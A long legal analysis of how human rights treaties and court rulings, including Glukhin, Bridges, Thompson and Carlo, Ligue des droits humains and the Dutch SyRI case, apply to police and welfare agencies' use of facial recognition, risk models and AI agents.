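The work that both searches share is harder to classify. The force bought one agent and tested one model for both. Because it intends to use the agent partly to investigate burglaries, it has to assess and test the agent for that purpose, and the counter-terrorism unit benefits from the result. But nobody has to test what the agent does with the unit's own databases, where mistakes could do the van owner much more harm.

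A security interest was arguably at stake when the agent passed on his name. On a loose reading of paragraph 32, the government could then retroactively exempt the burglary search too. The words "only if and insofar" better fit a stricter reading, which exempts only the unit's use of the name. A national court might have to choose between these readings without an international court to guide it on the AI Convention.

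In an EU country, the AI Act would apply to the agent because its purpose is not exclusively national security. Much of the police's counter-terrorism work would also count as law enforcement, which the Act regulates. Vogiatzoglou expects a supplier to need two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't, and doubts that the second would be profitable. Vogiatzoglou may underestimate how easily a supplier can divide an agent. The supplier could give the unit a separate account on the same model, with different instructions and databases, and call this a separate system.

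The ECHR would apply to both searches. The margin of appreciation would be wider for counter-terrorism, but the unit would still need an adequate legal basis. After *Ships Waste*, the transfer of the van owner's name is probably a separate interference. Convention 108+, once in force, would also cover both searches, and any exception for the unit would need a basis in law.

The force could avoid most of these disputes by applying the ordinary rules to every search. An officer who wanted to keep part of the log secret would first write down why that search concerned national security. The log could stay classified, but a judge could still read it if the van owner turned out to be an innocent supplier to hairdressers.

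## The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its committee

Most of the world's people live in states that the ECHR does not bind. For many of them, the main treaty on arrests, searches and surveillance is the ICCPR, which had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The Human Rights Committee, whose 18 members work part-time, interprets the treaty and reviews how states apply it. It also decides complaints from individuals against states that have agreed to this.

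### The articles an AI agent could breach

Suppose police ask an AI agent to find out who took part in a peaceful march against a mine. The agent compares camera footage with driving-licence photographs, reads social media posts and returns 300 names. Police arrest a man on the list who was at work during the march. They also send the list to the benefits office, which stops his payments. The case is invented, and the last column of the table is inference.

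| Article | What it protects | How it could apply to the march |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Privacy, against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference | The agent searched the photographs and posts of people whom nobody suspected of a crime |
| 21 | Peaceful assembly | People may avoid the next march because police can identify them |
| 9 | Liberty | A face match alone may be too weak a reason for an arrest |
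| 14 | Fair trial | If prosecutors charge the man, his lawyer needs to know how the police identified him |
| 26 | Equality | The agent may confuse faces more often in some ethnic groups |
| 6 | Life | Armed officers may act on a wrong match |
| 2(3) | An effective remedy | Some authority must be able to correct the list and restore the payments |

Article 26 is broader than the ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the ECHR, which applies only when the dispute also falls within the scope of another ECHR right. In *Zwaan-de Vries v. the Netherlands* (1987), the Committee applied Article 26 to unemployment benefit, although the ICCPR contains no right to that benefit. Dutch law required married women, but not married men, to prove that they were breadwinners. Under General Comment 18 (1989), a measure can discriminate through its effect, whatever its purpose. A claimant could therefore object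 to an AI agent that counts money from relatives as income if the rule mainly hurts one ethnic group and the state has no reasonable and objective grounds for it.

*Kavanagh v. Ireland* (2001) may be just as useful to claimants. A prosecutor sent Joseph Kavanagh for trial in a special court without a jury, and Irish law did not require the prosecutor to give reasons. The Committee found that Ireland had violated Article 26 because it had not shown reasonable and objective grounds for treating him differently from other people accused of similar crimes. A police force would have much the same difficulty if its AI agent singled someone out and the force could not reconstruct why.

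In General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, the Committee discourages states from developing or using autonomous weapons unless they have established that their use complies with Article 6 and other international law. An AI agent that suggests targets to a commander is probably not an autonomous weapon in this sense, but the commander's decision to fire would still have to comply with Article 6.

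### How "arbitrary" became a proportionality test

Article 8 of the ECHR lists the conditions for interfering with privacy, while Article 17 of the ICCPR only prohibits interference that is "arbitrary or unlawful". In General Comment 16 (1988), its published interpretation of Article 17, the Committee rejected reading those words to allow any search that a statute permits. An interference needs a basis in law, and even a lawful interference is arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the particular circumstances. The law must specify in detail when interference is allowed, and the authority it designates must decide case by case. The police in the invented case would have difficulty meeting that last condition, because no official decided individually whether to search for any of the 300 people.

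In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Committee held that an interference is reasonable only if it is proportionate to its aim and necessary in the circumstances. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, had complained about the criminal code of Tasmania, an Australian state, which banned sex between men. The Tasmanian authorities defended the ban as a protection against HIV and on moral grounds, although nobody had enforced it for years. The Committee found that the ban failed this test, partly because criminalising gay men tended to drive them away from HIV prevention programmes.

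The resulting test is close to the Strasbourg Court's, but the Committee does not formally grant states a margin of appreciation, which could help claimants. It expressly refused to do so in General Comment 34 (2011), on freedom of expression. A government could therefore gain less before the Committee than in Strasbourg by arguing that states have not yet agreed on how police should use AI agents. However, the Committee often accepts national courts' findings of fact, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

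General Comment 16 also covers computer files. It says people should be able to find out, in intelligible form, what personal data the authorities store about them and why, and to have errors corrected. By implication, this includes an agent's notes and summaries. The man in the invented case could use this right to get his name off the list if he learned that it existed.

### Surveillance at protests

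The Committee's most detailed guidance on surveillance technology is in General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly. People who march in public still have a right to privacy, and facial recognition or searching social media to learn who took part can infringe it. The authorities need a publicly accessible legal framework, and they may never use surveillance to intimidate participants. Independent and transparent oversight must cover any decision to collect, share or keep participants' data. The transfer of the 300 names to the benefits office would clearly fall short if nobody outside the police oversaw it.

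General Comment 37 accepts that surveillance can help detect threats of violence, and it does not ban facial recognition. However, it completely prohibits police at assemblies from using weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention.

The Committee's main guidance on privacy is 38 years old, and the Committee does not appear to be drafting a new general comment on privacy or one on AI. The list of planned texts in OHCHR's *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026) includes only one general comment by the Committee, on freedom of association. The Committee decided to write it in mid-2025 and had not adopted it by early November 2026 (Lipott, *Sixty Years on, UN Is Finally Interpreting Freedom of Association*, 2026). One member told governments in July 2025 that the Committee was considering how to address AI.

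The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose office is separate from the Committee, has moved faster, publishing a report in June 2026 on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report centers on human rights due diligence. The report may influence the Committee, but it does not bind states.

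### State reports and concluding observations

Every party to the ICCPR must report periodically on how it complies. Under the procedure many states now use, the Committee first sends questions, and the state's answers serve as its report. Campaign groups send their own evidence. The state's delegation then answers further questions in Geneva, and the Committee publishes its concerns and recommendations in concluding observations.

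The Committee reviewed the United Kingdom in March 2024. Privacy International's *UN Human Rights Committee urges United Kingdom to respect the right* reports that the Committee was concerned about growing police use of facial recognition to monitor peaceful gatherings, an issue the campaign group had itself raised. The Committee called on the United Kingdom to stop its police from using facial recognition or similar mass surveillance tools at protests, according to the text in Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 53*. This goes beyond General Comment 37, which asks for regulation and oversight. The recommendation would also cover an AI agent that identified protesters from camera footage, although the Committee did not mention agents.

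The British government has so far kept using facial recognition while moving to regulate it. According to Privacy International (2026), London's Metropolitan Police scanned around a million faces between January and May 2025, though this is not a count of protesters. The government has also consulted on a new legal framework for police use of biometric technologies. A detailed law would bring Britain closer to meeting General Comment 16 and could still restrict facial recognition at protests. But the Committee had asked Britain to stop using it at protests, and the consultation does not stop that use.

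In the same review, the Committee criticized a British data protection bill that would have forced banks to monitor the accounts of people who claim benefits. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and Parliament gave the benefits ministry a narrower version of the power in 2025. The Committee's criticism may have contributed to the narrowing, but the bill also had many domestic critics, so it is hard to give the Committee much credit.

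Some months or years after a review, the Committee checks progress on a few recommendations that it considers urgent. It gives each response a grade:

- **A:** largely satisfactory.
- **B:** partially satisfactory.
- **C:** not satisfactory.
- **D:** the state did not cooperate.
- **E:** the state acted against the recommendation or rejected it.

A bad grade has no legal consequence, but it gives opposition politicians and journalists something simple to quote. The Committee also grades few states. In the two sessions that ended in July 2025 and March 2026, it followed up on its reviews of only five states: Armenia, Germany, Botswana, Cambodia and Ukraine.

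### Individual complaints

The right of individuals to complain to the Committee comes from a separate treaty, the First Optional Protocol, which 116 states had joined by March 2026. A person must claim to be the victim of a violation of the ICCPR and must normally have tried the national courts first. The Committee cannot take a case while another international body is examining it. The two sides exchange written arguments, and the Committee publishes its conclusion, which the Protocol calls its "views".

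Whether someone can complain about a government's AI agent depends on the country. Britain and the United States have not joined the Protocol, so nobody can use it against the British police or the US Department of War. Ukraine and Germany have joined, but Germany made a reservation that excludes Article 26 complaints about rights the ICCPR doesn't itself guarantee, and housing benefit is not an ICCPR right. If the agent that Nettetal tested had discriminated against a claimant, the claimant probably couldn't have used the argument that won *Zwaan-de Vries*.

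The Committee does not seem to have decided any individual complaint about an AI system. The nearest case may be *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* (2021), which concerned a compulsory identity card that stored the holder's fingerprint data on a chip. Mauritian judges had struck down a central fingerprint database but allowed the cards. The Committee found a violation of Article 17 because Mauritius had not shown that it protected the data on the cards well enough. Maharajah Madhewoo did not have to prove that anyone had stolen his fingerprints. Someone whose records an AI agent can open might likewise complain about weak safeguards before anything goes wrong, but they would still have to show that the system affected them personally.

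People whose complaints reach a full decision nearly always win. In the same two sessions, the Committee found violations in 71 of the 72 complaints it decided on the merits, but it rejected another 16 as inadmissible and discontinued 43. This suggests that most claimants' obstacles come before the Committee considers the substance, and that the worst of them is delay. The complaints that a working group prepared for the March 2026 session dated from 2017 to 2025, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva (2026).

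### Cancelled sessions and growing backlogs

The Committee's rules require three sessions a year. In 2025 the UN cancelled the third for lack of money, the first such cancellation in the Committee's roughly 50 years. Speakers at an emergency meeting with governments that July put the backlog at more than 1,000 complaints, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Holds Emergency Meeting with States Parties* (2025). *UNGA81* (2026), by the International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group that follows the UN's ten human rights treaty bodies, reports that the UN cancelled another whole session in 2026. The treaty bodies, which include the Committee, lost about 40% of their scheduled meeting time that year, which postponed 51 reviews of states and more than 100 decisions on complaints.

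The Committee disposed of 131 complaints, including discontinued ones, in its two sessions up to March 2026. At that rate it would need more than seven years to clear a backlog of 1,000, even if it received no new complaints. It can work much faster with enough staff and time, and it adopted a record of more than 450 decisions in 2024. Extra meetings alone would not be enough, because the UN also lacks staff to prepare the cases. OHCHR counted 1,604 pending complaints across all the treaty bodies in January 2026, of which 845 were ready for a decision.

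Reviews of states are also late, partly because states are slow to report. In January 2026 the treaty bodies had 332 state reports waiting for review, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*. Many other reports have never arrived. UN staff told a meeting of the committees' chairs in June 2026 that the number of reports had fallen steeply since 2019, and that states using the Human Rights Committee's simplified procedure were missing its one-year deadline. A state has little reason to hurry if its report will wait four or five years for review. The committees can review a state that sends no report, but they did so only once in 2024 and 2025.

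The staff also calculated that a full round of reviews would take about 18 years on average if every state reported on time and the committees met twice a year, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). The chairs' target is eight years. Even that is a long time between reviews of how governments use AI agents, which they were barely using two years ago.

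In November 2026 the chairs described these problems to the UN General Assembly. Governments then prepared a draft resolution that, according to ISHR, mostly repeated the commitments made two years earlier and contained no new measures.

### China and the United States

China has signed the ICCPR but not ratified it, so the Committee can't review how police in Beijing use AI agents, and nobody there can complain to it. The Committee can review Hong Kong and Macao because Britain and Portugal extended the treaty to them before the handovers. China still reports on both, and the Committee reviewed them in 2022.

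China has ratified other human rights treaties, so it is still subject to some UN review. In 2018 the committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination expressed concern about mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including scans of their mobile phones at police checkpoints. China rejected the criticism, and there is little sign that it reduced the surveillance in response.

The United States ratified the covenant, but on terms that leave Americans little to enforce. Its five reservations cover matters such as the death penalty for people under 18 and a ban on war propaganda, and none concerns privacy. A declaration attached to the ratification has mattered more to claimants. It states that the treaty's main articles are "not self-executing", meaning that they don't take effect in American courts without a further statute. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme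 Court confirmed that the treaty binds the United States internationally but created no obligations that federal courts could enforce. An American whose records a police agent searched unlawfully would therefore have to rely on the constitution or a statute.

The United States also recorded its own understanding of equality, which allows it to treat people differently if the distinction is at least "rationally related to a legitimate governmental objective". Most fraud-detection systems would easily pass that test.

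That leaves the review of state reports, which the United States last went through in October 2023. Its recent conduct in the Universal Periodic Review is not encouraging. In that procedure, governments examine one another's whole human rights record at the Human Rights Council, a political body separate from the Committee. The United States missed its 2025 review, which the Council rescheduled for 10 November 2026. It failed to take part again, which no country had done before in the procedure's nearly 20 years, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). The United States has not formally refused its next review by the Committee, and its duty to report continues. The ICCPR has no withdrawal clause, and in the Committee's view no party can leave.

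### Do governments have to follow the Committee?

Sceptics point first to the text. The Protocol gives the Committee no power to issue binding judgments, and the ICCPR lets it only review reports and make "general comments". Joseph Kavanagh took the Committee's finding back to the Irish courts, but in 2002 Ireland's Supreme Court refused to quash his conviction because neither the ICCPR nor the Committee's views could override Irish law.

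The Committee accepts that it is not a court, but in General Comment 33 (2008) it argued that its views are authoritative and that states must cooperate with it in good faith. The ICCPR itself is binding, so a government that rejects a finding needs another defensible reading of the treaty. The International Court of Justice gave the Committee's argument some support in *Diallo* (2010), where it said it was not obliged to follow the Committee's interpretation but should give it "great weight". Such deference has limits, since in 2021 the same court declined to follow the UN's racial discrimination committee on the meaning of "national origin".

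The "serious weight" view seems right as a matter of law, but it is a weaker guide to what governments do. After *Toonen*, Tasmania kept its ban, but within the year Australia's federal parliament passed a law protecting private sex between consenting adults, and Tasmania repealed the ban in 1997. The Committee's view mattered because a national government was willing to use it against a state government. Where the national government runs the AI agent, as in the British benefits system, the claimant needs support from elsewhere, such as a court that uses the Committee's reading to interpret domestic law.

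The follow-up figures are also discouraging, with the treaty bodies still following up 1,784 cases in January 2026, according to OHCHR. The count may include states that have already complied, because the UN is short of staff to assess their replies. But a police force deciding whether to keep an AI agent that identifies protesters would have little reason to fear the Committee alone.

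## Policing: facial recognition, profiling and investigation

Court judgments bind police, and much of what courts have decided about police AI concerns facial recognition. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and retrospective facial recognition does the same with a stored picture. No case so far seems to involve an AI agent, though an agent could use facial recognition as one of its tools.

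### A protester in the Moscow metro

The leading judgment of the European Court of Human Rights is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name Glukhin, but the police identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not telling the city in advance that he would protest with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

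Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Court still believed him, because the police had no other explanation for finding him so quickly and the government did not comment when the Court asked about it directly. The government's lawyers also relied on a decree about metro cameras that identify "target persons", and the Court treated this as an implicit admission.

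The case against Russia suggests that a police force that keeps no log of its AI agent's work risks having a court accept the claimant's version of events. However, Russia had stopped communicating with the Court by then. A government that firmly denied using an agent and offered another explanation would be much harder to beat.

The Court found that the arrest and fine violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Glukhin had protested peacefully and obstructed nobody, and the authorities had considered only the need to punish his failure to notify them of the protest. The Court also found a violation of Article 8. The offence was minor, and the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which receive extra protection. The Court considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and required the "highest level of justification" for live use. The judges were unanimous and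 awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages.

In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether live facial recognition can ever be lawful. It accepted that the fight against terrorism and organised crime depends heavily on modern identification techniques. It had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law but decided the case on necessity, so it did not have to specify how detailed the rules must be. A police force that scans faces in a station to find a murder suspect can therefore still argue that it complies with the European Convention on Human Rights.

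The judgment was unlikely to change anything in Moscow. Russia had left the ECHR the year before, and by then the city had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition.

### Bridges: who is on the list, and where are the cameras?

The Law Gazette reported that Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, believed South Wales Police had scanned his face at a protest and while he was Christmas shopping. He lost his case in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

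The Court of Appeal found two gaps in the police force's rules. Officers could put people on the watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence about them, and no document contained criteria for where the cameras could go. These gaps left individual officers too much discretion, so the scanning lacked an adequate basis in law and violated Article 8. The court did not require a new statute, because English police have a common-law power to gather and use information, and a published local policy can set the missing limits.

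The force had also breached British equality law, because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The software almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match, and no officer saw it, so the court considered the effect on a passer-by negligible. The court also held that this effect did not gain weight from the number of other people scanned. This part of the ruling may have mattered more than the part Bridges won, because it makes scanning a million people little harder to justify than scanning a thousand.

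South Wales Police stopped its live deployments after the judgment and later resumed them under new rules. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and locations.

### Thompson and Carlo: the rewritten policy survives

On 23 February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, as his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually proved his identity with a photo of his passport on his phone. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police.

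The police replaced their policy that September and paid Thompson to settle his original claim. In March, two months before Thompson and Carlo sued, the police had already decided to review the old policy, but the lawsuit could still have influenced the new one.

The two claimants then challenged the new policy. They lost on 21 April 2026, when the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, held that it gave officers clear enough rules. The policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

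- **Hotspots.** Police may look for suspects in a crime hotspot, an area 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for growth in crime. They may also look for missing people where those people are likely to be.
- **Protective security.** They may protect critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence suggests a threat.
- **Specific intelligence.** They may look for a particular person where they have reason to expect that person.

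An authorising officer must also find each deployment proportionate, and an alert is not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

The claimants' expert estimated that police could put cameras in or near hotspots across 85% of London, or 62% counting only roads. The police put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6%. The judges thought the expert's figures were irrelevant, because a policy can cover most of a city and still be clear about when officers may act. They agreed with an earlier Supreme Court judgment that "how much discretion is too much" is a question for the proportionality test, and the claimants had not argued proportionality.

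Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the case tested the policy's contents, not how police apply it. For example, the police seemed to have used identical watchlists in different places, but the judges drew no legal conclusion from this. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras because that would be speculation, although the police had recently installed some in Croydon, in south London.

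The judgment seems weakest on how intrusive the technology is. Holgate and Farbey followed *Bridges* in treating it as more intrusive than ordinary photographs but less intrusive than DNA samples, and saw no significant change since 2020. They did not discuss *Glukhin* on this point, although the Strasbourg Court there demanded the highest level of justification for live use. British judges must take Strasbourg judgments into account, so the omission could be a good argument on appeal. The police would reply that Russian officers were looking for Glukhin himself, while the police are not looking for most Londoners who pass a camera.

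Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

### Britain still has no dedicated statute

The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) described the oversight of police biometrics as fragmented and hard to understand. The government consulted on a replacement from December 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 it announced that a Police Reform Bill would contain a new framework for facial recognition "and similar technologies", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. In July the Home Secretary was still settling the details (Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*).

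The government published its response to the consultation on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) still described the framework as a proposal. The watchdog's remit could probably include AI agents, depending on how Parliament defines "similar technologies". Until Parliament acts, police can still rely on the common law, data protection statutes and their own policies.

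The planned law is some evidence that litigation can influence Parliament even when claimants lose. But neither court ordered the government to legislate, and many others had asked for a statute.

### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The most specific ruling on police profiling is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the EU applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU's treaties and binds member states when they apply EU law.

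An EU directive requires airlines to give police units their booking data, such as passengers' names, routes, payment details and luggage. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Police may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and generally may not keep every passenger's data for five years.

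The directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight they give each one, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result effectively in court, a concern that could apply much more widely.

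As in *La Quadrature du Net*, a person must also check every match before the authorities act on it. The Court had good reason to insist on this, because human reviewers found that at least five in six of the people the automated systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

Besides changing the police's paperwork, the judgment led Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the Belgian statute in 2023. The judgment also prevents police units from buying a certain kind of system for this task, even if they document its use carefully.

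The Strasbourg Court doesn't seem to have decided a case on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. It also doesn't seem to have ruled on facial recognition again in 2025 or 2026.

### Error rates and discrimination

Article 14 of the ECHR, which bans discrimination, covers police scans because they interfere with privacy. Like Article 26 of the ICCPR, it can also apply to neutral rules with unequal effects. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children in special schools, the Court accepted that the government can have to disprove discrimination when reliable statistics show such effects.

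Whether a claimant could produce such statistics depends on which system the police used. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's official measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system wrongly matched about one in 6,000 faces. According to uncontested police evidence in court, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The police have since raised the score that triggers an alert from 0.6 to 0.64, which should reduce false matches. However, their average watchlist has 15,537 names, and a longer list makes false matches more likely.

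The system also performed well overall on the street. From January to early September 2024, it produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. It produced no false alerts in the rest of that year and 12 between January and 10 October 2025.

The small number of false facial recognition alerts makes bias hard to measure. The Metropolitan Police counted ten in the year to September 2025, and eight involved black people. Ten cases are too few to establish why that share was so high, and it also depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist.

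The newer official test is much worse for the government. The laboratory also examined the software that police forces used to search stored photographs in the Police National Database. The government released the results with its December 2025 consultation, buried deep inside it according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. At a low threshold, when the person in the picture was not in the database, the software still returned a match in these shares of searches:

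| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

These figures seem strong enough to shift the burden of proof under *D.H.* The government could reply that an officer checks the matches before acting and that it has bought a less biased replacement. The officer's check is a fairly weak defence if the officer sees only faces the software selected, because most of the wrong candidates still come from the same groups. The replacement may help with future searches but not with past ones.

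A claimant would still have to show that they were personally affected, and people rarely know when police have searched for their face. In *Thompson and Carlo*, the claimants barely developed their discrimination argument, but the judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law. A better-prepared case could build on that point.

*Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a black man whom police stopped at Zurich station for an identity check. The Strasbourg Court found that the circumstances raised a presumption of racial discrimination, which Switzerland did not rebut. The case involved no software, but a stop suggested by an AI agent could raise the same presumption.

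Police forces don't appear to have published comparable error rates for agents. Testing an agent would also have to cover more than face matching, because an agent could recognise every face correctly and still treat an arrest in one neighbourhood as more suspicious than the same arrest in another.

### What this implies for AI agents

This paragraph is inference. For an agent that searches police files, the questions in *Bridges* become whose records it may open and in which databases. A policy that lets it open any record "where relevant" would probably fail for the same reason as the South Wales watchlist. *Thompson and Carlo* gives police some reassurance that a court may accept broad powers if published criteria control them. The common-law power that supports live facial recognition might also support an agent that searches records the police already hold, but it would be a weaker basis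 for opening health or benefits files.

Police using AI agents will find it harder to argue, as in *Bridges*, that the effect on most people is negligible. That argument depended on the data being deleted almost immediately and no officer seeing it. An agent that rules someone out typically leaves a trace, such as a note that it read the person's custody record and found nothing. To rely on *Bridges*, a force would have to delete such notes quickly, perhaps keeping only a log of record numbers and times.

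An agent that proposes suspects may choose different criteria for each search, and nobody reviews them before it applies them. That was the Court's main concern in *Ligue des droits humains*. The underlying model often stays the same until the supplier updates it, so a government could argue that its agent is not self-learning, but the criteria would still be unreviewed. Using such an agent to screen air passengers would probably be unlawful unless officers fixed the criteria first. The ruling applies only by analogy to burglary suspects, because the word "pre-determined" comes from the directive on air passenger data.

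Courts have given much less guidance on AI agents that draft reports or sort evidence. British police already use AI to triage non-emergency calls, take notes and transcribe recordings, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). A wrong summary of an interview could influence the rest of the investigation.

The closest rulings concern the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the ECHR. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors investigating a failed bank used search software to select documents from a huge collection. The Strasbourg Court thought the defence should in principle have had a chance to search the collection for helpful evidence. It found no violation on this point, partly because the defendants had not asked a judge to order access. A defence lawyer could use the same reasoning to ask for the messages that an AI agent left out of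 its summary, and should ask early.

In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Strasbourg Court found that a teacher's trial for terrorism had been unfair. Turkish courts had convicted him mainly because he had allegedly used the messaging app ByLock, and he had no real opportunity to challenge the underlying data. Prosecutors who rely on an AI agent's report should therefore be ready to hand over the records behind it. The case does not settle whether they must also disclose the agent's instructions, the model version or its discarded drafts.

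There is also no ruling on how thoroughly an officer must check an agent's work. A person can compare two faces in seconds, but checking a twenty-page summary properly could require reading the 3,000 messages it summarises. That would take up most of the time police hoped to save.

### Do courts regulate only the paperwork?

Critics can object that these judgments led police to write better policies but then allowed them to scan far more people. The British figures largely support this objection.

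| Period | Police use | People scanned |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019, before the *Bridges* appeal | South Wales Police, about 50 deployments | Perhaps 500,000 |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Metropolitan Police, 130 deployments | 1,707,194 |
| Six-month pilot ending by June 2026 | Metropolitan Police, fixed cameras in Croydon | More than 470,000 |

The Metropolitan Police scanned roughly ten times as many people a month in the second period as South Wales Police had in the first. London is much bigger than South Wales, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but other evidence also suggests that police use of facial recognition is growing. The Home Office plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports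 that fixed cameras are due in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

The police have a reasonable case for expanding their use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* credits it with 962 arrests in London in a year, for offences including rape and robbery. The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. These figures don't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

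The courts are not to blame for all of this growth. Bridges won a temporary halt in South Wales, and Thompson and Carlo never asked the judges to find the scanning disproportionate. Written criteria for watchlists can also make a real difference to individuals, such as someone listed only because an officer wanted intelligence about them. *Glukhin* went further by condemning a particular use of the technology, and *Ligue des droits humains* did so by ruling out a type of system.

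The critics are right about scale, though. Under *Bridges*, a negligible effect on each passer-by still counts as negligible however many people are affected. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is stricter. Under it, the police consider a deployment less likely to be proportionate when it affects more people's rights, but they wrote that rule and can change it.

AI agents would make this gap in the law more important because they can read thousands of files cheaply. A court that looked at each file separately might find only a slight interference each time. A claimant's best answer is that an agent, unlike a camera that deletes unmatched faces, may connect what it finds in different files.

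## Welfare: fraud detection, eligibility and the right to an explanation

Long before AI agents existed, the Dutch government began linking records from different offices to detect possible benefits fraud. A court stopped the system in 2020 because it violated Article 8 of the ECHR. This remains the clearest example of a human rights treaty ending a government's use of welfare software, but treaties did little in two much larger scandals from the same period.

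### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") combined records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies, the immigration service and labour inspectors. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) says it is hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process.

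A government-designated agency first replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Each indicator, such as a bank account with savings that the tax authority knew about but the benefits office did not, carried points. If someone's points passed a threshold, the agency restored the name, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided whether to issue a "risk report". The report could stay in a register for two years, police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person concerned.

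Several civil rights groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The court accepted that benefit fraud was a serious problem. It also accepted that the government didn't have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called somewhat disappointing. But the court found SyRI disproportionate, mainly because the risk model was secret and no independent body checked a project before it began. Each participating office checked only whether its own data were necessary, so nobody outside the project assessed the combination of data.

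The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree but would not disclose the indicators, saying people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges couldn't verify that description, so they couldn't tell whether the model picked people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background. This was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. Anyone named in a risk report would also have struggled to contest it without knowing what had produced it.

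The court refused to order the government to disclose its risk models, and it did not hold that such models must be public. It said that other legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of insight into them. This suggests that a government could defend using an AI agent whose reasons remain unclear if an independent body tested the agent for bias, reviewed the combined data before each project and could stop the project.

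The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Rotterdam and some other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and the government had run only five projects under the SyRI law. The ruling was also narrow. The judges left in place the general power of these offices to share data, and did not order the government to destroy what it had collected. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets certain partnerships against crime and fraud pool and analyse data.

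### The childcare benefits scandal

The ECHR was much less help to Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters. For years the authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications staff examined, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

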